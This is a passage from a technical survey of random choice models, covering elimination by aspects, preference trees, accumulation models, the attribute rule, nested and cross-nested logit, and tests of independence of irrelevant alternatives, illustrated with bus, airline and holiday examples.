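Tversky showed that elimination by aspects is a random utility model, so it satisfies regularity. A model can give up strong transitivity and still satisfy regularity. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) point out in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* that neither property implies the other.

The model also sets a lower limit on the probability of choosing an option, which Batley and Daly call the multiplicative inequality. The probability of choosing i from a set of three can't be less than the product of the probabilities of choosing it over each rival separately. For the indifferent commuter, the car's share must be at least 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and regularity keeps it at or below 1/2. An analyst can check both limits without estimating any weights. Passing these checks doesn't prove that people eliminate by aspects, because other models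 satisfy them too.

The lower limit excludes some behaviour that seems sensible. Gul and colleagues describe a traveller who is indifferent between two destinations and doesn't care which airline to fly with. Airline r serves both destinations, s serves only the first, and t only the second. The traveller picks a destination at random, then an airline at random from those that fly there. When only r and s are available, the traveller always flies r to the second destination and flies it half the time to the first, so the probability of choosing r is 3/4. It is also 3/4 when only r and t are available, but 1/2 when all three are. The inequality requires this last probability to be at least 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/16, so no set of aspects and weights can reproduce these choices. If the destinations are the aspects, r has the only aspect that s has and one more, so Tversky's procedure never picks s over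 r. Gul and colleagues' own model, the attribute rule, allows this pattern.

### Preference trees

The model is flexible, but it can involve a large number of aspects. An analyst can merge aspects that belong to exactly the same options, because they always eliminate the same options. Even then, every group of options except the full set could have its own aspect. With n options, that makes 2^n − 2 possible aspects, which is 1,022 for ten options and more than a million for twenty.

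In 1979 Tversky and Shmuel Sattath reduced the number of aspects by arranging them in a tree. Each branch is an aspect, and each option sits at the end of a path from the root and has all the aspects along that path. In an example from Kohli and Jedidi's *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models* (2017), the first fork separates ground travel from air travel. The ground branch divides into train, bus and car, and the air branch into first, business and economy class. A tree with n options needs at most 2n − 2 branches, or 18 for ten options.

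The tree also makes the probabilities easier to calculate. At each fork, the chooser takes a branch with probability proportional to the branch's weight plus the weight of everything beyond it. In the bus example, the bus side of the tree has a total weight of (1 − c) + 2c = 1 + c and the car has a weight of 1, so the commuter takes a bus with probability (1 + c)/(2 + c), as before. Tversky and Sattath proved that this shortcut always gives the same probabilities as elimination by aspects on the same tree.

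A tree can't represent similarities that cut across each other. Suppose a commuter who likes red vehicles is choosing between a red car, a red bus and a blue bus. The red bus shares its colour with the car and its mode with the blue bus. If the tree splits by mode first, it separates the two red vehicles, and if it splits by colour first, it separates the two buses. Either way, the tree leaves out one of the similarities, while the full model can include both.

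Even a small tree can have more weights than the data can determine. Batley and Daly count four weights in a tree with three options, two of them similar, but the shares in that choice set provide only two independent numbers. Shares of 1/2 for a car and 1/4 for each of two buses are consistent with nearly identical buses that are each as good as the car, but equally consistent with Luce's rule if the buses are unrelated and the car is worth twice as much as either. To tell these explanations apart, the analyst also needs choices from smaller sets, such as the car against one bus.

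There is little evidence on how well trees predict. Gensch and Ghose (1997), in *Improving PRETREE's predictive capabilities*, found that Tversky and Sattath's model predicted market shares less well than their own modified version of it, which used more information. Trees are still important in economics, where they are known as nested logit models. Batley and Daly proved that a three-option tree can always match the probabilities of a nested logit model and vice versa, and Kohli and Jedidi extended the result to larger trees.

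### Objections to the model

Elimination by aspects can't produce the attraction effect because it satisfies regularity. Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid (2014), in *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model*, describe a British grocery-shop experiment in which 19% of customers chose Spar, a cheap brand of baked beans, over Heinz. When the experimenters added a more expensive version of the Spar beans, 33% chose the original Spar beans.

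Suppose the expensive tin has some of the cheap tin's aspects and no others. Adding it then introduces no new aspects, and it always loses to the cheap tin if both survive the earlier eliminations. Tversky's model therefore predicts that exactly 19% will still choose the cheap tin. This is closer to the truth than the fall predicted by Luce's rule, but the model explains neither the rise nor the compromise effect.

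A more practical objection is that the model doesn't specify what the aspects are. The economist Daniel McFadden saw considerable potential in it for econometrics, but complained in 1981 that the reasoning behind it gave little guidance on how to specify the weights. Kohli and Jedidi say the model has seen little practical use, and suggest this is partly because it had no theory of errors until theirs and partly because it seemed too far removed from utility maximisation.

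Gul and colleagues think the problem is harder still, because which attributes matter depends on the person choosing. A yellow bus and a red bus are duplicates for someone who ignores colour but not for someone who cares about it. In their view, the analyst has to infer the attributes from choices, since inspecting the buses won't show whether a person cares about colour. Some statistical methods can estimate elimination by aspects without assuming a fixed form for it, but no method can recover overlap that doesn't affect the data.

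### Models that accumulate evidence

Psychologists have responded to the failure with attraction by building models in which preference develops over time. A person gathers evidence for each option and chooses when one option has enough, or is far enough ahead. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, extended an earlier model of this kind to choices among several options. It updates the preferences at each moment by

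P(t + 1) = S · P(t) + C · M · W(t + 1).

Here P(t) lists the current preference for each option, M is a table of each option's score on each attribute, and the vector W gives the attention paid to each attribute. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), which uses the theory to imitate human trade-offs, makes the usual assumption that a person attends to one attribute at a time and switches between attributes at random. The matrix C compares each option's score with the average of the others. S carries earlier preferences forward and lets options suppress each other, more strongly when they are more similar.

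The similarity effect comes from the switching of attention. Suppose the commuter cares equally about privacy, where the car scores 1 and each bus 0, and time to read, where the car scores 0 and each bus 1. At each moment spent thinking about privacy, the car gains 1 and each bus loses 1/2. At each moment spent thinking about reading, the car loses 1 and each bus gains 1/2. If we ignore suppression and the commuter decides after a fixed odd number of moments, the car wins whenever privacy has had more than half the attention, which happens half the time. Otherwise the buses tie for first, and a little random noise decides between them. The car's share is therefore 1/2, and each bus's share is 1/4.

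If the commuter instead gave both attributes equal attention at every moment, all the gains and losses would cancel, leaving the three options tied. Independent noise would then determine the choice, and each option would win a third of the time. Attention in this model has much the same effect as drawing an aspect in Tversky's, since both make similar options rise and fall together.

Suppression between options produces the attraction effect. The preference for an inferior option soon becomes negative, and suppression by a negative amount raises the preference for the better option next to it. Because this takes time, the theory predicts that attraction and compromise effects will grow as people deliberate longer, whereas elimination by aspects makes no prediction about deliberation time.

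*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes another accumulation model, the leaky competing accumulator, which uses a different mechanism. In this model, people compare every pair of options and weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages. If option A beats a decoy and option B is A's main rival, A has one large disadvantage, against B. B has two, against A and the decoy, so it accumulates less preference.

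In the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, evidence for each option grows at a constant rate, and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. According to *Multi-objective Bayesian optimization for Likelihood-Free inference in sequential sampling models* (2024), the model draws each option's rate independently, around an average that depends on comparisons between the options' attributes. In decision field theory, random variation is correlated between similar options, but here the draws are independent, so the similarity effect has to come from the average rates.

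A good fit to the similarity, attraction and compromise effects is weak evidence for any one of these mechanisms, because different models can fit all three equally well. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) proposed another accumulation model, in which people compare two options on one attribute at a time and count how many comparisons each option wins. Noguchi and Stewart found that this model accounted for the three effects just as well as decision field theory and the linear ballistic accumulator did.

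Eye movements offer a more direct test. In the studies that Noguchi and Stewart draw on, people looked back and forth between two options on a single attribute, most often between the two most similar options. This supports the idea that people consider one attribute at a time, but it is harder to reconcile with elimination by aspects if people check every remaining option against each aspect they draw.

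Ronayne and Brown object that the earlier accumulation models need more than one mechanism to produce all three effects, and that researchers can estimate most of these models only numerically. The models also don't show how to find the aspects. The table M in decision field theory must contain a score for every option on every attribute, so the analyst must already know whether the commuter cares about the colour of the bus.

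## Which choice rules ignore exact duplicates?

Elimination by aspects and decision field theory both need a list of features before they can treat two buses as alike. Gul and colleagues instead define duplicates by how people choose. Two options are duplicates if swapping one for the other, in any choice set, never changes the probability of choosing any remaining option. A red bus and a yellow bus are duplicates only if the traveller takes the train equally often whichever bus is running. If the traveller prefers red, the red bus takes more trips from the train than the yellow bus would, so the two are not duplicates.

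The definition also applies to groups of options. Groups A and B are duplicates if

P(i | A ∪ C) = P(i | B ∪ C)

for every group C that has no option in common with A or B, and for every option i in C. One option can therefore be a duplicate of a pair.

### The attribute rule

Gul and colleagues then propose a choice rule with two random draws. The chooser first draws an attribute from all those present in the choice set, with probability proportional to its weight. The second draw picks one of the options that have this attribute, in proportion to how strongly each has it:

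P(i | C) = Σ [w(a) / W(C)] · [n(a, i) / N(a, C)]

The sum runs over the attributes a of option i. W(C) is the total weight of the attributes present in C, n(a, i) is a whole number measuring how intensely option i has attribute a, and N(a, C) is the total of these intensities over all options in C. If all options with the attribute have intensity 1, the second draw is equally likely to pick any of them.

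If the attribute "bus" has a weight of 3 and "train" a weight of 2, a traveller choosing between one bus and the train takes the bus with probability 3/5 = 0.6. With all three buses available, each has a probability of 3/5 · 1/3 = 0.2. The train has a probability of 0.4 in both cases, and adding more identical buses would not change it.

In the airline example, the attributes are the two destinations, each with a weight of 1. Airline r flies to both, s only to the first and t only to the second. The rule gives r a probability of 3/4 against s or t alone and 1/2 when all three are available, as required. Under Luce's rule, the probabilities for the two pairs imply that r is worth three times as much as s or t, so r would have a probability of 3/5 when all three are available.

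The pair {s, t} is a duplicate of r here. Suppose there is also a train to a third destination, again with a weight of 1. The traveller takes the train a third of the time whether the other options are r alone, s and t, or all three airlines.

Because of the multiplicative inequality, no version of elimination by aspects closely matches the traveller's choices of airline. After the first draw, a chooser who eliminates by aspects keeps looking for something that separates r from s, whereas a chooser who follows the attribute rule picks one of them at random.

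Unequal intensities let the rule handle options that are not exact duplicates. The earlier traveller picks a Hawaiian holiday with an extra dollar over the same holiday without it 99% of the time, but is evenly split between Acapulco and either Hawaiian holiday. The rule matches the traveller's choices for all three pairs if "Hawaii" and "Acapulco" have equal weights, and the holiday with the dollar has "Hawaii" at intensity 99 while the plain one has it at intensity 1. Acapulco is then still chosen half the time when all three holidays are on offer.

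Unequal intensities can also produce cycles. Gul and colleagues give an example with three options and three equally weighted attributes. Each option has one attribute at intensity 4 and another at intensity 1, arranged so that the first option beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 3/5. Elimination by aspects can't produce such cycles because it implies moderate transitivity.

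*LESS is More* (2020) adapts the attribute rule to robot trajectories.

### Which axioms single out the rule

Suppose people choose from group A more often than they would from group B when each group is offered alongside the same other options. The independence axiom requires this ranking to stay the same when those other options change. Gul and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, if the available options are varied enough, Luce's rule is the only one that satisfies independence.

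The traveller with three buses violates it. Against one other bus, a bus gets 1/2 of the trips and the train gets 0.4, so the bus ranks higher. Against two other buses, a bus gets 1/3 and the train still gets 0.4, so the train ranks higher.

Their second theorem replaces independence with two conditions:

- Weak independence keeps the original requirement, but only where the competition doesn't overlap with the groups being compared. Two groups overlap if they have an option in common, or if some duplicate of one has an option in common with some duplicate of the other. Airline r overlaps with s, because the pair {s, t} is a duplicate of r and contains s.
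- Elimination of duplicates says that adding a duplicate of something already available doesn't change the probability of any option that doesn't overlap with what it duplicates, or with the rest of its group.

In a setting that Gul and colleagues call strongly rich, a choice rule satisfies both conditions if and only if it is a complete attribute rule. An attribute rule is complete if, for every attribute, at least two options have only that attribute.

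The proof derives the attributes' weights from the options that have a single attribute, keeping one from each family of duplicates. These options don't overlap, so weak independence amounts to full independence among them, and by the first theorem they must follow Luce's rule. Their Luce values become the weights. Every other option has a duplicate made up of a group of single-attribute options. An attribute's intensity is the number of options in that group that carry it, so intensities are whole numbers. For example, the Hawaiian holiday with the dollar behaves like 99 copies of the plain one.

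Strong richness is a demanding assumption. For any two groups of options, A and B, and any probability between 0 and 1, there must be a third group that shares no options with B and brings A's share to exactly that probability when it competes with A. Every group must also have a duplicate built from single-attribute options. No finite list of options can meet these conditions. The paper's example has infinitely many irrelevant variants, such as bus colours, at every possible level of desirability.

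The analyst can infer the weights, the intensities and even the list of attributes from the choices, because any two sets of weights and intensities that fit the same choices differ only in their units of measurement.

### What the rule allows

The third theorem shows that, for finite sets of options, every attribute rule is a random utility model, and attribute rules can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired.

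To show the second half, start with a random utility model, which amounts to a probability for each possible ranking of the options. Each ranking becomes an attribute weighted by its probability, and every option has every attribute. Within each attribute, the intensities fall steeply down the ranking, for example from 1,000,000 for the top option to 1,000 for the next and 1 for the last. Whenever the chooser draws this attribute, the top option wins more than 99.8% of the time. Steeper intensities make the match to the random utility model as close as required. The number of attributes grows quickly, from six for three options to more than three million for ten.

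Attribute rules can also reproduce elimination by aspects, since it is a random utility model, but the reverse isn't always possible. They include Luce's rule too, in which each option has its own attribute. A commuter who takes the car, the blue bus and the red bus a third of the time each is therefore following an attribute rule, with separate attributes for the two buses. Attribute rules make it possible to ignore duplicates, but they don't determine which options a given person treats as duplicates.

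The attribute rule is a random utility model, so it satisfies regularity and can't produce the attraction effect. Gul and colleagues suggest allowing attributes with negative weights, which an option could share with a decoy. Suppose option A has an attractive quality worth 3 and a high price worth −1, while option B has a low price worth 2. A's probability is (3 − 1)/4, or 50%. If we add a decoy with the same high price and a small merit worth 0.5, A and the decoy split the −1 equally. The decoy's probability is then zero, and A's rises to 2.5/4.5, or about 56%. With negative weights, the rule is no longer a random utility model.

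### Duplicates in a sequence of choices

Duplicates appear when people choose in stages, even if no two options are alike. Going to the station and deciding there between two trains leads to the same outcomes as choosing between them at home. Gul and colleagues add an axiom that the opportunity to choose from a group of options later is a duplicate of the group itself. Under this axiom, a traveller who could drive instead will drive equally often whether they would choose between the trains at home or at the station.

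Offering the same outcome repeatedly can still change how often people end up with it. Suppose a seller offers two equally attractive holidays in three successive rounds, and in the first two the buyer can also wait. The buyer has a 1/2 probability of ending up with each holiday. If the seller withdraws one holiday from the last round, the probability that the buyer ends up with that holiday rises to 13/24, or about 54%, because a buyer who has it in mind now has less reason to wait. Gul and colleagues note that experimenters have done little work on random choice in stages, so nobody knows whether people behave this way.

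### Luce's rule with replicas

Faro (2023), in *The Luce model with replicas*, keeps much closer to Luce. The options fall into classes of replicas, each class has one value, and only the classes present in the choice set count. The chooser picks a class by Luce's rule and then takes any available member with equal probability. If class K has value v(K) and m of its members are available, each has probability

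v(K) / (m · Σ v(L)),

with the sum running over the classes present. This is an attribute rule in which every option has exactly one attribute, with an intensity of 1. Gul and colleagues had already described such rules as extensions of Luce's, and Faro supplied axioms for them.

Faro argues that the model is more parsimonious than other answers to the duplicates problem. An analyst needs only the classes and one value for each. But the model can't represent partial similarity. It satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which the students choosing between celebrities violated, and it can't account for the 99% preference for the extra dollar. It also can't give r a probability of 1/2 in the airline example. The choices between pairs make r worth three times as much as s or t, so r's probability in the full set is 3/4 if s and t are replicas and 3/5 if they aren't. *Categorize and randomize*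 (2024) argues that options which are comparable without being exact replicas can produce other context effects as well.

A rule can also handle the duplicate buses correctly but wrongly treat different options as duplicates because they are equally desirable. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) weakens Luce's axiom so that adding a red bus halves the blue bus's share and leaves the car's unchanged. With three options, the probability of choosing the one of middle desirability is the product of its probabilities of beating each of the others in a pairwise choice. The model treats options as similar when they are close in desirability. If a commuter values a bicycle at 2 and a car and a bus at 1 each, the model gives the bicycle a probability of 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, exactly as if the car and the bus were duplicates. Luce's rule gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which seems more sensible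 for three quite different ways to travel.

### Paying for information

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, reach a similar result without any attributes. Their chooser doesn't know exactly what each option will pay, has some prior beliefs about it, and can learn more at a cost. The cost is λ for each unit by which the information is expected to reduce the chooser's uncertainty, measured as entropy. The chooser decides what to find out, and then takes the option that looks best. When the true rewards are r, the best strategy chooses option i with probability

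P(i | r) = p(i) · exp(r(i)/λ) / Σ p(j) · exp(r(j)/λ).

This is the Boltzmann model with 1/λ as the consistency constant β, except that each option has a weight p(i). The weight is the overall probability of choosing i, averaged over everything the chooser thinks might be true. The chooser's beliefs and the cost of information determine the weight as part of the solution.

Matějka and McKay treat two options as duplicates if the chooser knows in advance that they will have the same value, even without knowing what it is. In the formula, the terms for two such buses have the same exponential, so only the sum p(red) + p(blue) matters. The chooser therefore faces the same problem as with one bus, and the best total weight for the buses doesn't change.

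Their example has a train worth 1/2 for certain and buses worth 1 if fast and 0 if slow, with even odds. Let λ be 0.4. With a single bus, the problem is symmetrical and the two weights are 1/2 each. The table shows the train's share after the traveller learns of a second bus that always runs at the same speed as the first.

| | Buses are fast | Buses are slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bus | 22% | 78% | 50% |
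| Two buses, rational inattention | 22% | 78% | 50% |
| Two buses, Boltzmann model | 13% | 64% | 38% |

The Boltzmann model still has the duplication problem when it is derived from a minimum entropy of choice, because splitting trips between two labels raises that entropy. Here the penalty depends only on what the traveller learns about speeds. Tossing a coin between two identical buses requires no information, so it adds no penalty.

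For the same reason, the theory doesn't determine how the two buses divide their share. Splitting the bus trips evenly is optimal, but so is taking the red bus for all of them. The attribute rule with equal intensities and the model with replicas both build in an even split.

When the speeds of the two buses are not perfectly correlated, the second bus gives the traveller another chance of a fast ride. With λ at 0.4 and unrelated speeds, the formula gives each bus about 42% of trips and the train 15%. A traveller who ignored all information and gave the three options equal weights would take the train on a third of trips on average. If the speeds are negatively correlated strongly enough (a correlation below about −0.3 in this case), the traveller never takes the train, even though both buses are sometimes slow.

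The result depends on what the chooser knows beforehand. If all three options look the same in advance, and any of them might turn out best, the weights are equal and the model reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann model, even on days when two of the options happen to be equally good. A visitor who doesn't know that two buses follow the same route may therefore treat them as separate options, while a regular passenger treats them as one.

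Ghaderi (2026), in *Attention-Entropy Random Utility*, writes that models of this kind inherit independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but this is true only while the weights are fixed. Adding an option generally changes the weights, which changes the odds between the existing options.

The model can also violate regularity. Matějka and McKay describe a chooser who always takes a safe option, because the risky alternative probably pays nothing and isn't worth investigating. They then add an option that pays a large amount in one state of the world and loses the same amount in the other. Learning the true state is now worthwhile, and the chooser sometimes finds that the original risky option is the best of the three. Adding the new option therefore raises the probability of choosing the original risky option from zero, which can't happen under any attribute rule with positive weights.

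### What the theorems offer when data are sparse

Analysts rarely have anything close to a strongly rich set of options, and the swap test can mislead when there are only a few. For example, suppose a commuter drives half the time and uses each of two identical buses, one red and one blue, a quarter of the time. The test checks whether the car and the blue bus are duplicates by swapping one for the other and seeing whether the shares of the remaining options change. If the red bus is the only other option, its share is 1/2 against either of them, so the test wrongly treats the car as a duplicate of the blue bus. If an identical green bus is also running, the red bus gets 1/4 of the trips when the third option is the car but 1/3 when it is the blue bus, which shows that the two are not duplicates.

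Gul and colleagues acknowledge that without richness, several sets of attributes, weights and intensities can fit the same choices. Collecting more choices from the same options may not help. Attribute rules can imitate any random utility model, so they share its problems. Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that if the choices are to determine a random utility model's probabilities uniquely, the fraction of possible rankings it can include falls rapidly to zero as the number of options grows. With many options, an analyst therefore has to rule out nearly all rankings in advance.

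For an analyst with only a few choice sets, the second theorem is therefore more useful for deciding which sets to collect than for estimation. The swap test requires pairs of sets that differ only in which of the two suspected duplicates they contain. Each set should also include at least two other options, because the test can miss a difference when there is only one.

Real data seldom include every choice set, or even every pair of options, so Alós-Ferrer and Mihm characterise Luce's rule for any collection of choice sets. An analyst can therefore test whether the rule fits the available sets, although a failure doesn't show which options overlap.

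Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, give a method for finding groups of similar options in imperfect data. They put two options in the same group if the odds between them never depend on what else is available. Estimated odds always vary a little, so the method picks the grouping that comes closest to satisfying the theory. It checks no more candidate groupings than there are options. But constant odds don't prove that two options are duplicates. If a car, a train and two identical buses follow the model with replicas, the odds between the car and the train are also constant, so the method groups the car with the train, just as it groups the two buses.

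Pairwise choices can be enough to measure similarity if the analyst assumes which features matter. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes each option by measured attributes and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of them. Like the models that Carroll and De Soete favour, its model divides the difference in utility by a distance between the options. The analyst infers from the choices how much each attribute contributes to that distance. An even split between a red bus and a blue one doesn't show whether colour matters, but a choice between the red bus and a slightly faster blue bus does. If colour matters very little, almost everyone takes the faster bus. The method still can't identify an exact duplicate, because the model assumes that any difference in a measured attribute puts some distance between two options.

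## How do nested and generalized-extreme-value logit models group similar options?

Economists and transport planners usually decide in advance which options are similar and group them into nests. The nested logit model lets the random errors of options in the same nest rise and fall together, while errors in different nests stay independent. Kovach and Tserenjigmid describe it as the most widely applied generalisation of the Boltzmann model. Researchers have used it to study demand for cars, air travel and telephone services.

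### A shared error within each nest

The Boltzmann model adds an independent Gumbel error to each option's reward. In nested logit, the utility of option i in nest k is

r(i) + s(k) + λ(k) · e(i).

The term s(k) is a random shock that affects every option in the nest equally, such as a shortage of parking that makes every bus more appealing. The term e(i) is a separate Gumbel error for each option. The dissimilarity parameter λ(k), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the randomness is specific to each option. The shock s(k) has the distribution that makes the two random terms sum to a standard Gumbel error.

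The option's own part of the error then accounts for a fraction λ² of the error's total variance, so the errors of two options in the same nest have a correlation of 1 − λ². At λ = 1 there is no shared shock, and the model is the Boltzmann model.

The choice probabilities follow in two steps. When the commuter compares two buses, the shared shock cancels out, leaving r(i) + λ · e(i). Dividing by λ turns this into a Boltzmann choice with larger differences in reward:

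P(i | nest k) = exp(r(i)/λ(k)) / Σ exp(r(j)/λ(k)), with the sum running over the available options in the nest.

The best option in the nest then competes with the other nests. Its utility is again a Gumbel draw, shifted up by λ(k) · I(k), where

I(k) = ln Σ exp(r(j)/λ(k))

is the inclusive value, or log-sum, of the nest. The choice between nests is therefore another Boltzmann choice:

P(nest k) = exp(λ(k) · I(k)) / Σ exp(λ(l) · I(l)), with the sum running over all the nests l.

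Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of choosing option i. If a nest has only one available option, λ(k) · I(k) equals that option's reward, so λ(k) doesn't affect the choice probabilities.

Suppose the car and the two buses all have a reward of zero, and the buses share a nest. The bus nest then has λ · I = λ ln 2, and

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ).

| λ | Correlation between the buses' errors | Car | Each bus |
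|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 45.7% | 27.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 50% | 25% |

Even a correlation of 0.75 closes only about half of the gap between the Boltzmann answer and the plausible one.

The Boltzmann model gives m identical buses a bonus of ln m, and nesting reduces it to λ ln m. With λ at 0.1 and a hundred buses, the car gets 39% of trips instead of 1%. Its share still goes to zero as the number of buses grows, for any λ above zero.

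The same bonus appears in studies of housing, where a neighbourhood may contain thousands of similar homes. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) describes Steven Lerman's study of Washington, D.C., which added λ ln N to the appeal of a census tract with N dwellings. John Quigley's study of Pittsburgh used the limit where λ goes to zero, so a type of housing was worth as much as its best dwelling, and the number of dwellings made no difference.

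### Constant odds inside a nest

The odds of option i against option j in the same nest are exp((r(i) − r(j))/λ), which don't depend on any other option, so IIA holds within a nest. For two options in different nests, IIA holds only with respect to options outside both nests. With λ at 0.5, adding the blue bus changes the odds of car against red bus from 1:1 to about 1.4:1, but adding a train in its own nest leaves them unchanged.

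A nest that is too broad therefore recreates the original problem among the options inside it. If the analyst puts trams and buses together under "public transport", a second identical bus takes the same proportion of passengers from the tram as from the first bus. Analysts usually fix this by putting the buses in a smaller nest inside the larger one.

Because the formula divides rewards by λ, a small λ makes the choice between near-duplicates sensitive to small differences in reward. Suppose λ is 0.01 and an extra dollar adds 0.046 units of reward. The holiday traveller then picks Hawaii with the dollar over plain Hawaii 99% of the time, but over an Acapulco trip as good as plain Hawaii only 51% of the time.

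### When λ is above 1

The formulas still give probabilities when λ is above 1, but the shared shock would need a negative variance, which is impossible. Suppose λ is 2 and a commuter takes the car four times as often as a single bus, so the bus gets 20% of trips. Adding a second identical bus makes the nest as attractive as the car, so the two buses together take half the trips. The original bus's share rises from 20% to 25%, which violates regularity.

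Estimates above 1 do occur. *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides on nested logit, reports a travel model with one nest for private modes and another for public ones. The estimates are 2.16 for the private nest (standard error 0.47) and 1.56 for the public nest (standard error 0.35). The relevant comparison is with 1, and the private estimate is about 2.5 standard errors above it and the public one about 1.6. The software marks both as highly significant, but it tests them against zero.

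If we took the public estimate at face value and applied it to the commuter, a second identical bus would cut the car's share from 50% to 25%, which is worse than the Boltzmann model's 33%. Grouping options doesn't guarantee a correction for similarity, because the estimated λ can make the error larger.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid suggest that a λ above 1 means the options in a nest complement each other, and cite a study of product bundling that found such a value. Kenneth Train, McFadden and Moshe Ben-Akiva interpreted it differently in 1987, as a sign that people switch more readily between nests than within them. If so, the analyst has probably grouped the options into the wrong nests. A λ above 1 doesn't always rule out random utility, since for some rewards the probabilities still satisfy regularity.

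### McFadden's generating function

McFadden's 1978 paper also gave a general recipe for models with correlated Gumbel errors, known as generalized extreme value models. It starts with a function G(y(1), …, y(n)), which has one positive argument for each option and meets four conditions:

- G is never negative.
- Multiplying every argument by the same number multiplies G by that number.
- G grows without limit as any one argument does.
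- Differentiating G with respect to several different arguments in turn gives a result that is never negative after an odd number of steps and never positive after an even number.

Any such function corresponds to a random utility model in which the probability that every error i falls below x(i) is exp(−G(e^(−x(1)), …, e^(−x(n)))). The fourth condition ensures that this distribution never has a negative density. With y(i) = exp(r(i)), the choice probabilities are

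P(i | C) = y(i) · G_i(y) / G(y),

where G_i is the derivative of G with respect to y(i). The second condition makes these probabilities sum to one.

The simplest choice is G = Σ y(j). Its derivatives all equal 1, so the formula gives exp(r(i)) / Σ exp(r(j)), the Boltzmann model. For nested logit, let S(k) be the sum of y(j)^(1/λ(k)) over the options in nest k, and set

G = Σ S(k)^λ(k), with the sum running over the nests.

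For an option i in nest k, this gives

y(i) · G_i = S(k)^λ(k) · [y(i)^(1/λ(k)) / S(k)].

Dividing by G gives the probability of the nest times the probability of the option within it, as before.

The recipe's fourth condition sets the upper limit on λ. Differentiating G with respect to two options in the same nest gives a positive quantity multiplied by (λ − 1). The condition requires this product to be zero or negative, so λ can't exceed 1. McFadden's theorem guarantees that the model is a random utility model for any rewards when 0 < λ ≤ 1.

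Planners often want to know how much a new service benefits travellers. In these models, the expected utility of the best option is ln G plus a constant of about 0.577. In the bus example, G is 2 with one bus and 1 + 2^λ with two. Adding the second bus raises expected utility by ln(3/2), or 0.41 units, when λ is 1, by 0.19 when λ is 0.5, and by nothing in the limit where λ goes to zero. A planner who used the Boltzmann model, where λ is 1, would therefore overstate the benefit of a second bus that differs only in colour.

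In *Choice Probability Generating Functions*, Fosgerau, McFadden and Bierlaire (2012) extended the method beyond Gumbel errors. They showed that any model adding random errors to fixed rewards has a generating function whose derivatives give the choice probabilities.

### Options that belong to several nests

No tree can represent both similarities, of colour and of mode, among a red car, a red bus and a blue bus. Cross-nested logit can, by dividing each option among several nests. Its generating function is

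G = Σ [Σ (α(i, k) · y(i))^(1/λ)]^λ,

where the outer sum runs over the nests k, the inner sum over the options i, and α(i, k) is the fraction of option i that belongs to nest k. The fractions for each option add up to one. Generalized nested logit also lets λ differ between nests.

The paired combinatorial model gives every pair of options its own nest and λ, and divides each option equally among its pairs. Suppose the three vehicles are equally attractive, λ is 0.5 for the two pairs that share a color or a vehicle type, and λ is 1 for the pair made up of the red car and the blue bus. The red bus then gets 29% of trips and the other two get 35% each. The red bus gets the smallest share because it competes closely with both of the others.

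This model can't fully merge duplicates, however. For a car and two identical buses, with λ at 1 for both pairs that include the car, it gives

P(car) = 1 / (2 + 2^(λ − 1)),

where λ is the parameter for the pair of buses. The car's share rises from 33% at λ = 1 to only 40% as λ approaches zero. Half of each bus remains in a pair with the car, where it still competes as a separate option. The number of pairs also grows quickly, to 45 for ten options.

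A more basic problem is that cross-nested logit's flexibility makes it hard to test. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that if the analyst is free to choose the nests, the fractions and any positive λ, the model can reproduce any set of choice probabilities exactly, provided every option has some chance of being chosen. This includes probabilities that show the attraction effect or other violations of regularity. Keeping λ at or below 1 restores regularity, but they note that Fosgerau and colleagues proved that such models can still approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the nests are right, and any testable content comes from the restrictions the analyst imposes beforehand.

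### Testing for constant odds

*Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1984) proposed two kinds of test for whether analysts need nests. In one, the analyst fits a nested logit model and tests whether λ equals 1, which requires choosing the nests first.

The other kind, usually called the Hausman-McFadden test, doesn't require the analyst to specify nests. Suppose an analyst has estimated how travel time and cost affect commuters' choices. The analyst then removes the red bus from the choice set, drops everyone who took it, and re-estimates the effects from the remaining commuters. If the odds between the remaining options don't depend on the red bus, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance. The test statistic is the squared difference between them, scaled by the expected sampling variance of that difference. A large value is evidence against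 the Boltzmann model.

The test doesn't show what commuters do when there is no red bus, because everyone in the data could have taken it. If the model contains only a constant for each option, both sets of estimates reproduce the observed shares exactly, so there is no difference to test. The evidence has to come from how choices vary with time, cost or commuters' characteristics.

Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao's 1985 test compares how well the estimates fit instead of comparing the estimates themselves. Fry and Harris (1993), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, explain the procedure:

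1. Split the sample at random into halves A and B, and estimate the full model on each.
2. Average the two sets of estimates, with a weight of about 0.71 on A and 0.29 on B.
3. Remove an option, and estimate the model again on those in B who chose one of the others.
4. Compare how well the averaged estimates and the new ones fit the choices of this last group.

The unusual weights balance two errors. An earlier test used the same people for both sets of estimates and accepted constant odds too often, while another used entirely separate people and rejected them too often. Because the split is random, two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions.

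Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, checked both tests on 10,000 simulated four-option datasets for each sample size. They also proposed a test based on pairs of options. If the Boltzmann model is right, then among people who chose either of two options, the choice between those two follows an ordinary logistic regression. Estimating the model doesn't require every pair, so the test checks whether all the pairs give consistent estimates.

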